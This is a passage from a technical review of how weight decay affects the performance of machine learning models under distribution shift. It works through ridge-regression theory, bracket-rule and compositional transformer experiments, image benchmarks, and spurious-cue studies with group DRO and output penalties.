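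Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions and the original coefficient vector has length 1. After the shift it has length κ and points at an angle θ to the original. With no training data, ridge regression outputs zero for every input, and its error (leaving out the label noise) is κ². With unlimited data it learns the old coefficients exactly, so its error is the squared distance between the old vector and the new one:

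1 − 2κ cos θ + κ².

The second error is smaller only if κ cos θ exceeds ½. Nguyen and colleagues show that the error moves steadily from one value to the other as data accumulate, so below ½ any amount of training data is worse than none. They call the change at ½ a phase transition, and the threshold does not depend on label noise.

If the coefficient vector keeps its direction, more data hurts once the vector has shrunk to less than half its length. If it keeps its length, more data hurts once it has turned by more than 60°. If some features stop predicting the label, more data hurts when those features made up more than half of the vector's squared length.

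When some features vary more than others, the effect of adding training data depends on which features shift. Ridge regression needs less data to learn coefficients on high-variance features. If a strong shift affects only those features, the error can rise at first and then fall as the model learns the rest. If the shift affects only low-variance features, the error falls at first and may rise later, when the model has enough data to learn their outdated coefficients.

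Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, and the results closely matched the theory. When the relation changed strongly between the examples and the final question, longer prompts made the predictions worse. Experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed similar patterns.

Patil and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large problems, more data never raises the error, even under an arbitrary shift, provided that λ is the best choice for the shifted distribution and is allowed to be negative. The harm that Nguyen and colleagues describe therefore comes from using a λ that suits the wrong distribution.

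Even the best λ would not solve the problem. When the inputs vary equally in all directions and data are unlimited, the penalty shrinks the learned coefficient vector without changing its direction. If the true vector turns by 60° between training and test but keeps its length, the best λ is 1, which halves the learned vector and lowers the error only from 1 to 0.75.

### One strength for all directions

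An L2 penalty applies the same λ in every direction, so a λ large enough to remove noise from weak directions also shrinks the weights along strong ones. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, study the consequences for models with more features than examples. They assume that the training inputs vary strongly in a few major directions and weakly in many minor ones, and that the relation between input and label is the same in training and test.

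If the total test variance in the minor directions is no larger than in training, the error of ridge regression falls as quickly with more data as it would without a shift, regardless of how that variance is spread among those directions. If the variance grows substantially, the error in some cases falls only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many examples.

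A simple calculation shows how a rate like this can arise. Take a strong direction with variance 1 and coefficient 1, and a weak direction with training variance s and a true coefficient of 0. For small λ, shrinking the strong coefficient adds about λ² to the error. If the label noise has variance 1 and the weak direction's test variance rises to 1, the noise in the weak coefficient adds about s/(nλ²), as long as λ is much larger than s. Raising λ increases the first error and lowers the second. The λ that minimises their sum gives a total of about 2√(s/n).

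Tang and colleagues show that principal component regression, an explicit subspace constraint that fits only the major directions, avoids this trade-off. In these cases its error falls in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many examples reduce it tenfold. However, the guarantee requires the true signal to lie mainly in the major directions. In the earlier example, dropping a weak direction with a true coefficient of 1 gives an error of 1 after the shift, compared with 0.83 for ridge regression and 0.01 for no penalty with 10,000 examples.

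*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) compares weight decay with logit regularisation, which penalises a classifier's logits (its outputs before they are converted into probabilities) instead of its weights. In a linear model, a penalty on the squared output acts on each weight in proportion to the training variance s of its direction. In the regression example, such a penalty with strength α gives a shrinkage factor of s/(s + αs) = 1/(1 + α), which is the same for strong and weak directions.

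Beck and colleagues compared logit penalties with weight decay on data in which one feature gives the label exactly and the rest are noise. They prove that any convex logit penalty leads to perfect test accuracy when there are fewer features than examples, because only putting all the weight on the informative feature gives every training example its ideal output. Weight decay, which they tested at one strength, did not reach perfect accuracy across the same range, and its accuracy depended on the scale of the noise.

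A stronger L2 penalty would not remove that dependence. In the limit of a very strong penalty, the weights become proportional to the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). This average still contains some noise. With 0.7 features per example and an informative feature of size 1, accuracy is about 88% when the noise features have a standard deviation of 1 and about 62% when their standard deviation is 2.

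In these comparisons the noise has the same scale in training and testing. If it grows only at test time, logit regularisation can be the riskier choice. When the informative feature is itself noisy, the classifier also puts some weight on the noise features, and Beck and colleagues show that this weight is inversely proportional to their scale in training. Noise features with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore get weights ten times as large as they would with a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation then rises to 1 at test time, their effect on the output grows tenfold. An L2 penalty limits the damage by discouraging large weights on such weak features.

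## What do experiments find when weight decay is varied and networks are tested on shifted data?

In experiments, weight decay affects results on shifted data most when several rules fit the training data equally well. It can then determine which rule a network applies to new inputs, but this is not always the intended rule. On image benchmarks the effect is usually small, and weight decay tends to help on shifted data only when it also helps on data resembling the training set.

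### Three rules for strings of brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested, such as `(()())`, and were labelled true. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as `(()))`, and were labelled false.

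Two rules fit these data perfectly. The equal-count rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nested rule also requires every closing bracket to have an opening partner before it. The rules give different answers only for strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers in the wrong order. The OOD test consisted of 1,000 such strings. Li and colleagues scored it by the nested rule, so a network that follows that rule gets 100% and one that follows the equal-count rule gets 0%.

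The 270 trained networks had one, two or three layers and a λ of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds seen in training.

On the OOD strings, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without decay used a third rule, answering true if the string started with an opening bracket and false otherwise. This first-symbol rule scores about 55% because that share of the OOD strings starts with a closing bracket. The networks can't have relied on it for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. All 60 one-layer networks trained with decay followed the equal-count rule.

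Whether decay helped depends on which rule was intended. Decay raised the average OOD accuracy of the one-layer networks from about 67% to 100% if the intended rule was equal-count, but lowered it from about 33% to 0% if the nested rule was intended. Decay also made the networks agree with each other, which is useful because testing one then reveals how the others behave. But the rule they agree on may not be the intended one, and nothing in the training data indicates which rule is intended.

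The direction of weight decay's effect depended on network depth. Two-layer networks tended towards the nested rule, and they reached high OOD accuracy more reliably with decay. In three-layer networks, decay increased the preference for equal-count. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest for a network depends on its hyperparameters. Only 28 of the 270 networks scored 90% or more on the OOD test.

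They suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. Many one-layer networks seemed to follow the rule for a time, and some may later have learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Weight decay would then remove the rule because the data no longer support it, just as it removes a network's response to missing input directions.

Whether decay can do this in time depends on the optimiser. With the learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, AdamW would shrink an unused weight by one millionth of its value per step. Even after a million steps, one for each example shown in training, 37% of the weight would remain. An L2 penalty under plain Adam would act much faster, because Adam also rescales the gradient of the penalty. A weight with almost no gradient from the data would move towards zero by about 0.0001 per step, so a weight of 0.02 would be close to zero within a few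 hundred steps.

### New combinations of familiar operations

Training can also lead a network either to memorise answers or to learn the parts of a task separately. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers to apply two operations in a row to a number. The four possible operations were adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8, giving 16 ordered pairs. Training covered 14 pairs, and the OOD test used the other two. A network passes this test if it learns each operation, but not if it memorises a separate rule for each pair.

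Zhang and colleagues varied the weight decay strength λ and the size of the starting weights. Strong decay and small starting weights made networks more likely to learn the operations. With other settings, networks did well on new examples of the familiar pairs but failed on the new pairs.

They found a similar difference on COGS, a language task that tests networks on new sentence structures. Two groups of networks both exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar structures, but the group with strong weight decay and small starting weights did significantly better on new ones. Because the groups differed in both settings, we can't tell from this comparison how much weight decay contributed.

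Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, varied weight decay and the size of the starting weights separately. In the task, each of eight operations rearranges 16 symbols, and the networks trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations. Without decay, accuracy on the other 19 pairs was 13% to 17%, whatever the size of the starting weights. With λ = 0.001 and moderate starting weights, it reached 90%. At λ = 0.003 or above, it fell back to the level without decay unless the starting weights were small.

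Ali also applied decay for only 5,000 of the 20,000 training steps, at four times the strength. The table shows accuracy on new pairs.

| Steps with decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 400 to 5,400 | 93% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| All 20,000, at normal strength | 91% |

Ali explains this by saying that decay has no effect in the first few hundred steps, because the network has not yet begun to favour memorising over learning the operations. But decay from step 0 to step 5,000 also covers steps 400 to 5,000, most of the successful period in the next row. Decay in the first 400 steps would therefore have to cancel the later benefit, whereas Ali's explanation says it has no effect.

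It is also hard to see why decay at λ = 0.001 would raise accuracy from 15% to 91%, or why tripling λ would undo the gain. Under the update rule Ali gives, with a learning rate of 0.003, this decay shrinks an unused weight by only about 6% over the whole run. The effect of timing also appeared with SGD and in four-layer networks, but each average in the table comes from only three or four runs.

The benefit didn't extend to every task of this kind. On a SCAN test in which networks must use a new command inside longer instructions, Ali's two-layer transformers failed under every decay schedule. Zhang and colleagues saw an improvement on another SCAN test, but they again changed the starting weights along with λ.

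### Gains beyond better accuracy on familiar data

If weight decay reduces overfitting, accuracy may rise on both familiar and shifted data. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early study of regularisation in video games, varied the L2 penalty while training agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, then compared their performance on those levels and on unseen ones. Researchers had seldom regularised game-playing agents before then, because they usually trained and tested them on the same levels. But the same generator produces CoinRun's training and test levels, so a gain on unseen levels would be evidence of less overfitting, not of protection against domain shift.

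To separate the two effects, we need to know how much OOD accuracy normally rises with accuracy on familiar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots one against the other for a wide range of models. It uses the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. For many shifts, the models lie close to a straight line on this scale.

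For models trained on CIFAR-10, the shifted data was a second collection of similar photographs. Changing the regularisation, model size or optimiser settings moved models along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to OOD accuracy, but rarely off it. The line accounted for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. The same pattern held for several other shifts, including foggy images and satellite photographs from later years. Under shifts like these, weight decay is unlikely to help unless it also improves accuracy on familiar data.

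The line also helps interpret an experiment that seems to show extra robustness. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0 and λ = 0.001. Weight decay raised accuracy on ordinary test images from 92.03% to 94.46%, a gain of 2.4 points. On low-resolution images, the gain was more than 6 points.

The second gain is larger in percentage points, but not necessarily on the probit scale, where accuracy on ordinary images improves by about 0.19. If the line for low-resolution images has a slope of 1, the same improvement would raise a network's accuracy on those images from 50% to about 57%. Higher accuracy on ordinary images could therefore explain all of the second gain.

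It can't account for Lu's result with added Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The network with weight decay lost accuracy faster than the one without. Lu's explanation is that decay makes a network depend more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail. Lowering the resolution removes mostly fine detail, but noise disturbs the coarse patterns too.

Lu supports this with a small network trained to fit the sum of three sine waves. With λ = 0.001, the network captured 3% less of the slowest wave, and 43% and 34% less of the two faster waves.

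The evidence from ResNet-18 is weaker. During training, the energy in the fine-detail part of the network's filters grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay and 2.4 times with it. But shrinking all the weights equally would also lower this energy, and ResNet-18 has normalisation layers that cancel the effect of such a change. The measurement therefore doesn't show that decay altered the balance between coarse and fine detail.

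Gaussian noise is also one of the shifts for which Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. Ordinary accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but 93% when the noise varied along the same directions as the images.

In a simulation, the linear classifiers that did best on data with Gaussian noise were those with stronger L2 penalties. A few of the 500 features had 100 times less variance than the rest, so large weights on those features improved accuracy on the original data. Noise in every feature makes large weights harmful, as in the robustness guarantee for ridge regression.

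Lu's network showed the opposite effect. This may be because it has normalisation layers, and small weights don't necessarily make a network with such layers less sensitive to noise.

The clearest sign that weight decay does more for shifted data than raise accuracy on familiar data comes from iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras. The shifted photographs come from cameras at new locations. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, some with weight decay and some without. Those fine-tuned with decay were more accurate at the new locations than the trend among the others would predict from accuracy at the familiar locations.

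The most accurate networks at both the familiar and the new locations were trained without weight decay, although decay gave higher accuracy at new locations for a given accuracy at familiar ones. For networks trained from scratch, the measurements were too uncertain to show whether decay had this effect.

In the bracket experiment, every network scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so accuracy on familiar data could not have predicted OOD accuracy. Something similar can happen with real images. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on tissue samples from a new hospital. In such cases, tuning λ on familiar data gives little indication of how a network will perform after the shift.

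### Benchmarks with entirely new domains

DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021, trains models on several domains and tests them on one left out. For example, a model might learn to recognise animals in photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then be tested on sketches. This protocol would suit measuring the effect of λ, but recent studies that follow it often treat weight decay as a background setting.

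Weight decay (λ) differs between domain generalisation studies, but their methods and networks differ too, so comparing their scores would not reveal the effect of λ. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) sets λ to 0, *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses 0.0001 on all five of its datasets, and *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses 0.05 for its transformers. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) leaves λ untuned to save computation.

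Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, varied λ from 0.000001 to 0.01, along with five other settings, and trained ResNet-18 with 64 combinations on each of eight tasks from two image benchmarks. Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains ranked the combinations in nearly the same order as accuracy on the new domain. The average rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.94 for the two benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical order.

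Zaveri then tried to improve on this by favouring settings that worked consistently when one of the training domains was left out. Over 14 further domains, this changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0), so choosing settings by ordinary validation worked about as well.

Weight decay probably caused little of the difference between Zaveri's networks, because each training run lasted only 200 steps. Even at the highest learning rate and the highest λ, AdamW would have shrunk an unused weight by 0.6% in that time. The correlations therefore mainly reflect the other settings. In a broader comparison of pretrained networks, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that SGD with λ = 0.0001 gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, whatever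 the learning rate.

Studies outside image classification have also found small effects. *Robust Generalization Strategies for Morpheme Glossing in an Endangered Language Documentation Context* (2023) tested six values of λ on a model that labels the meaningful parts of words. Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed. On unfamiliar documents, it was 74.6% without decay, 73.7% with λ = 0.01 and about 75.1% with the best value, λ = 0.75. The 0.9-point drop with weak decay is larger than the gain of about 0.5 points with strong decay, which suggests that some of these differences may be chance. The gain also looks larger than it would on new documents, because the best of the six values was chosen by its score on these ones.

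In particle physics, *RINO* (2026) compared five combinations of weight decay and dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training. The networks were trained on labelled data from one collection to recognise the sprays of particles that top quarks produce, then tested on another collection. For networks trained only on labelled data, average OOD accuracy over ten runs varied by 1.5 percentage points between the five combinations, and none beat the default λ of 0.05. For three methods that first trained on unlabelled data, it varied by 0.9, 1.0 and 5.0 points. Some of this variation may come from dropout rather than weight decay.

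## Does weight decay stop a network from relying on misleading cues?

Weight decay does not reliably stop a network from relying on a misleading cue, and in ordinary training it can increase that reliance. An L2 penalty favours the features that produce the required outputs with the smallest weights, whether or not those features still predict the label after a shift.

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1. One input feature, the core feature, equals y, and a second, the cue, equals 3y throughout training. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ fits the training data perfectly if w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. Using only the core feature requires weights of (1, 0), whose sum of squares is 1. Using only the cue requires (0, 0.33), with a sum of about 0.11. The minimum-norm solution is (0.1, 0.3), with a sum of 0.10, so 90% of the output comes from the cue. If the cue later flips to −3y, the output becomes 0.1y − 0.9y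 = −0.8y, and every prediction is wrong.

For squared error, an L2 penalty of strength λ gives the weights 1/(10 + λ) and 3/(10 + λ). Raising λ shrinks both by the same factor, so the output after the flip has the wrong sign for every λ. The outcome does depend on the scale of the features. If the cue were y/3 instead of 3y, it would supply only 10% of the output, and the predictions would still have the correct sign after the flip.

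### When the cue sometimes fails in training

In this example the cue always matches the label in training, so the data give no reason to prefer the core feature. Most real cues have exceptions, such as a few cows photographed on sand instead of grass. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies the simplest dataset of this kind. The core feature again equals the label y, but the cue has the same sign as y in only a share p of the examples and the opposite sign in the rest.

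They point out that the max-margin classifier ignores such a cue. An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, and the max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. With a cue of size 3, both w₁ + 3w₂ and w₁ − 3w₂ must be at least 1. Any weight on the cue lowers one of these, which only a larger w₁ can offset, so the solution with the smallest weights is (1, 0).

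A stronger L2 penalty brings the cue back. For squared error and a cue of size 3, the weight on the cue is

w₂ = λr / ((1 + λ)(9 + λ) − r²), with r = 3(2p − 1).

The table gives the results for p = 0.95. The last two columns show the margin.

| λ | Core weight | Cue weight | Margin, cue agrees | Margin, cue opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
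| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.85 | −0.42 |

Without a penalty, the model fits every example using the core feature. The penalty shrinks the weight on that feature, and a small weight on the cue restores most of the lost output for the 95% of examples where the cue matches the label. Once λ exceeds about 0.24, the model gets all the other examples wrong. Its training accuracy is still 95%, but its accuracy would be zero on data where the cue always opposed the label.

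As λ grows further, the ratio of the cue weight to the core weight approaches 2.7. Gradient descent starting at zero takes its first step in exactly this direction, so stopping training very early also favours the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this early preference can fade very slowly even without a penalty. For a classifier trained by gradient descent on an exponential loss, the cue's contribution relative to the core feature's falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring t, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

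To test this in neural networks, they built a dataset containing two copies of every image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that opposed it. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until there were ten for every opposing copy. Duplicating examples does not change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the unbalanced dataset relied more on the cue.

### Memorising the exceptions

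Large networks usually fit all their training examples, but they often still use an imperfect cue because they can memorise the exceptions. Judging by the simple dataset, we would expect them to ignore the cue if trained for long enough.

The preference for small weights also exists without weight decay. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, cite earlier results for linear classifiers that can separate the classes perfectly. Gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier, and so does the solution with an L2 penalty as λ approaches zero.

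Whether the max-margin classifier uses the cue depends on how large its weights must be to fit the data without it. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier on image features needs larger weights to fit more images. Fitting the whole dataset with core features alone therefore requires a weight vector of some length W, while fitting only the exceptions requires a much shorter one, of length M. A classifier that uses the cue for the majority and core features only to correct the exceptions can therefore have smaller weights overall.

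For a cue of size 1, they prove that the weight on the cue is at least

1 − 2√(M/W).

If M is 1% of W, the cue weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the cue lowers an example's margin by twice the cue weight, so an example with a margin of 1 would drop to −0.6 or less. The stronger the correlation in training, the fewer exceptions there are and the smaller M becomes. The theorem also gives an upper bound of W/M − 1, which approaches zero when fitting the exceptions takes almost as much weight as fitting everything.

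Sagawa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting the examples that a model must memorise. In their setting, the core feature is noisier than the cue. Many additional noise features give each example a nearly unique pattern, and a model memorises an example by putting weight on its pattern. With a core feature of size 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, about 160 out of 1,000 examples fall on the wrong side of zero. If only 50 examples contradict the cue, a model that follows the cue has far fewer to memorise than one that follows the core feature, so its weights can be smaller. They prove that the max-margin classifier in this setting gets at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group wrong, although their theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each example that contradicts the cue.

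A classifier can rely on a misleading cue even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. The core feature always equalled the label, while a cue ten times as large agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other features were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier had fitted every training example. But on data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, though the core feature alone would have given 100%.

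They explain that the classifier can fit the exceptions with small weights by adding a small multiple of each exception's noise vector, multiplied by its label, to the weights. With d noise features, this raises the margin of each exception in proportion to d, but changes the margins of other examples only by random amounts that grow with √d. For k exceptions and a cue of size B, fitting all the examples this way requires a sum of squared weights of about 4k/d + 1/B², ignoring overlaps between the noise vectors. With 10 exceptions, 1,000 noise features and B = 10, that is about 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

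Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the core feature when there are enough noise features, the cue is large enough and there are few enough exceptions. This can happen even with fewer features than examples, so the problem does not require more weights than data.

Puli and colleagues also tried weight decay, on a version with 800 features. Setting λ to 10⁻⁸ raised accuracy after the shift to about 50%, which is no better than chance, and larger values made accuracy worse than with no decay. The harm from larger values agrees with the calculation for squared error, since the cue produces more output for the same weight. The small gain is harder to explain, because they report using AdamW, which at λ = 10⁻⁸ would shrink an unused weight by only 0.1% even after 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 1.

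Removing data can work much better than penalising weights. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were equally large, which left 3.4% of the CelebA photographs of celebrities. A large network trained on this remainder to recognise blond hair had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the photographs with extra weight on the rare groups. With few majority examples left, a network that relies on the core features has much less to memorise.

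### Ordinary training and group DRO

The best-known test of a strong L2 penalty against misleading cues is Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used three datasets and divided each into groups by label and cue:

- Waterbirds contains 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
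- CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the cue is gender. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

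They compared two training objectives. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest average loss of any group. It keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each gradient step by the weight of the example's group. Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, but not for later data.

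They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the two image datasets, first with the usual λ of 0.0001 and then with λ = 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and λ | Ordinary, training data | Ordinary, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0.0001 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, 1.0 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
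| CelebA, 0.0001 | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, 0.1 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |

The strong penalty lowered worst-group test accuracy under ordinary training and raised it under group DRO. Under ordinary training on CelebA, average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8% with the stronger penalty, so an engineer who tuned λ on average accuracy would have chosen the setting that did worse on the rarest group.

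When Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty, they also lowered the learning rate to keep training stable, from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds and from 0.0001 to 0.00001 on CelebA. So although λ rose 10,000-fold on Waterbirds and 1,000-fold on CelebA, the shrinkage per step rose only a hundredfold on both. A lower learning rate also slows the fitting of rare examples, so some of the effect may come from slower training.

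The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with seven values of λ from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. They do not explain why. Group DRO did improve worst-group accuracy on this dataset when they stopped training after three passes through the data, reaching 77.7% compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

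### Why the same penalty has opposite effects

With the usual λ, networks trained with either objective fit almost every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so it matters little whether training minimises the average loss or the highest group loss. On CelebA, both objectives gave a worst-group accuracy of about 100% on the training data and 41.1% on the test data. The networks had memorised many of the rare examples of blond men instead of learning to recognise their hair colour.

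A strong L2 penalty prevents the network from memorising examples, so it can no longer fit all of them. Under ordinary training, errors on small groups add the least to the average loss. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so getting all of them wrong would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points. Under group DRO, the same mistakes would give that group the highest loss, and training would concentrate on it. The network then has to use features that work for every group.

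The formula for the simple dataset shows the same reversal. If the examples that agree with the cue and those that oppose it have equal total weight, p is effectively 0.5 and r is zero. The weight on the cue is then zero for every λ, and the penalty only scales down the core weight. Group DRO gives the same result here, because any weight on the cue would increase the loss of one of the two groups.

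The penalty helps by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy. For the worst group in CelebA, the gap fell from about 59 points to 3 under ordinary training and to 7 under group DRO. When the gap is small, a network that is accurate on rare training examples is also accurate on new examples of the same kind, but the penalty does not make the network accurate on those training examples.

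Group DRO usually needs group labels, but they don't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which together with hair colour made 64 groups. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% using ordinary training.

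### Other ways to limit memorisation

Later experiments support this explanation. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) varied λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 for a linear classifier with 10,000 random features, using Waterbirds and synthetic data. Ordinary training had a high worst-group error at every λ. When they gave rare groups extra weight, the error was lowest with a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit to the training data. With equal-sized groups, λ made little difference. A small ResNet trained on CelebA with λ = 0.1 showed a similar pattern.

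Extra weight on rare groups needs a strong penalty to make a difference, because it doesn't change the final solution of a classifier that fits every training example. That solution is the max-margin classifier, which must give each example a margin of at least 1, however much weight the example has in the loss. But if a model is too small to fit every example, the loss weights influence which ones it gets wrong.

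Stopping training early has almost the same effect as a strong penalty. In the 2019 experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained the image networks for one pass through the data. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA under group DRO, but 6.7% and 25.0% under ordinary training, as one would expect if the first gradient steps favour the cue.

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, limited memorisation with differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example can change the trained model much. Their algorithm caps the size of each example's gradient and adds noise. They trained ResNets on CelebA and oversampled rare groups. Oversampling had little effect on accuracy for blond men under ordinary SGD, where training and test accuracy were far apart, but raised it as intended under the private algorithm.

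They also prove a bound on the average gap between training and test data in accuracy, or in any other measure between 0 and 1. Under the strictest type of privacy, the bound is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This limits the gap to 5 percentage points for ε = 0.1, but only to 46 for ε = 1. At looser privacy settings, the evidence for the benefit therefore comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

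### Tuning weight decay without group DRO

Ordinary training can do better with careful tuning. Puli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on CelebA with eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay (λ between 0.0001 and 0.1). Worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points, and the best combination reached 72.8%. The 2019 study reached only 47.8% with ordinary training after tuning λ and the stopping time.

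Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong decay make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing without limit. The best network came from the 13th pass through the data, when its loss was about the same for examples that followed the cue and examples that did not. Puli and colleagues compare the loss of two runs that differ in both learning rate and λ, so the comparison does not show how much decay contributed.

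The gain also depended on group labels. Puli and colleagues chose the best settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing the cue. When they chose by accuracy averaged over the two hair colours, worst-group accuracy was only 57.5%. Only two of the eight combinations exceeded 60%, so an engineer without group labels could easily miss them.

Penalising the outputs worked more consistently than penalising the weights. When a cue agrees with the label in most examples, a model that relies on it has larger margins on those examples than on the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting with fewer features than examples, a classifier with exactly the same margin on every example must use only the core feature. They therefore tested losses that discourage large margins. One adds a multiple of the squared output to the usual loss, much like the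 logit penalties that Beck and colleagues studied.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups are a cue for toxicity.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Penalty on squared output |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 80.5 |
| CelebA | 72.8 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 69.9 |

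Puli and colleagues tuned weight decay for both losses, so the improvement was beyond what weight decay alone could provide. They again used group labels to choose the settings, but the output penalty also did better when they chose settings without those labels. In that case, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 70.3%, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary loss.

### Weight decay and feature masks

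Engineers can mark the parts of each input that the network should ignore, instead of labelling groups. *Right for the right reasons*, a 2017 method, uses these marks, called masks, to penalise the gradient of the output with respect to the irrelevant features, and also includes an ordinary L2 penalty. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) examined how much of the benefit comes from each penalty.

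One of their tests was Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey patch to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In training, the shade of the patch reveals the digit, but in testing it is unrelated to the digit. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% for a network trained without masks or weight decay and 85.4% for the 2017 method. Because the 2017 method used both masks and weight decay, this comparison can't show that the masks caused the improvement.

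Ghitu and colleagues then reduced the share of training images with masks. To their surprise, the worst-group accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed, as long as λ stayed the same. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy fell quickly for most methods when λ moved away from its tuned value. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay may have been the main protection against the cue, or at least a necessary part of that protection, in earlier work of this kind.

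This also complicates one of their main comparisons, in which older methods lost accuracy quickly as the share of masks fell. The researchers reduced λ in proportion to that share, so weaker decay could account for much of the loss.

Weight decay may help on Decoy MNIST because a network needs large weights to read the shade of the patch, which covers only a few pixels and can appear in any of four corners. The digit covers many more pixels, so a network can recognise it with small weights on each. In the example with a cue of size 3, by contrast, the cue required the smaller weight. This is only a possible explanation, since Ghitu and colleagues did not vary the size of the patch.

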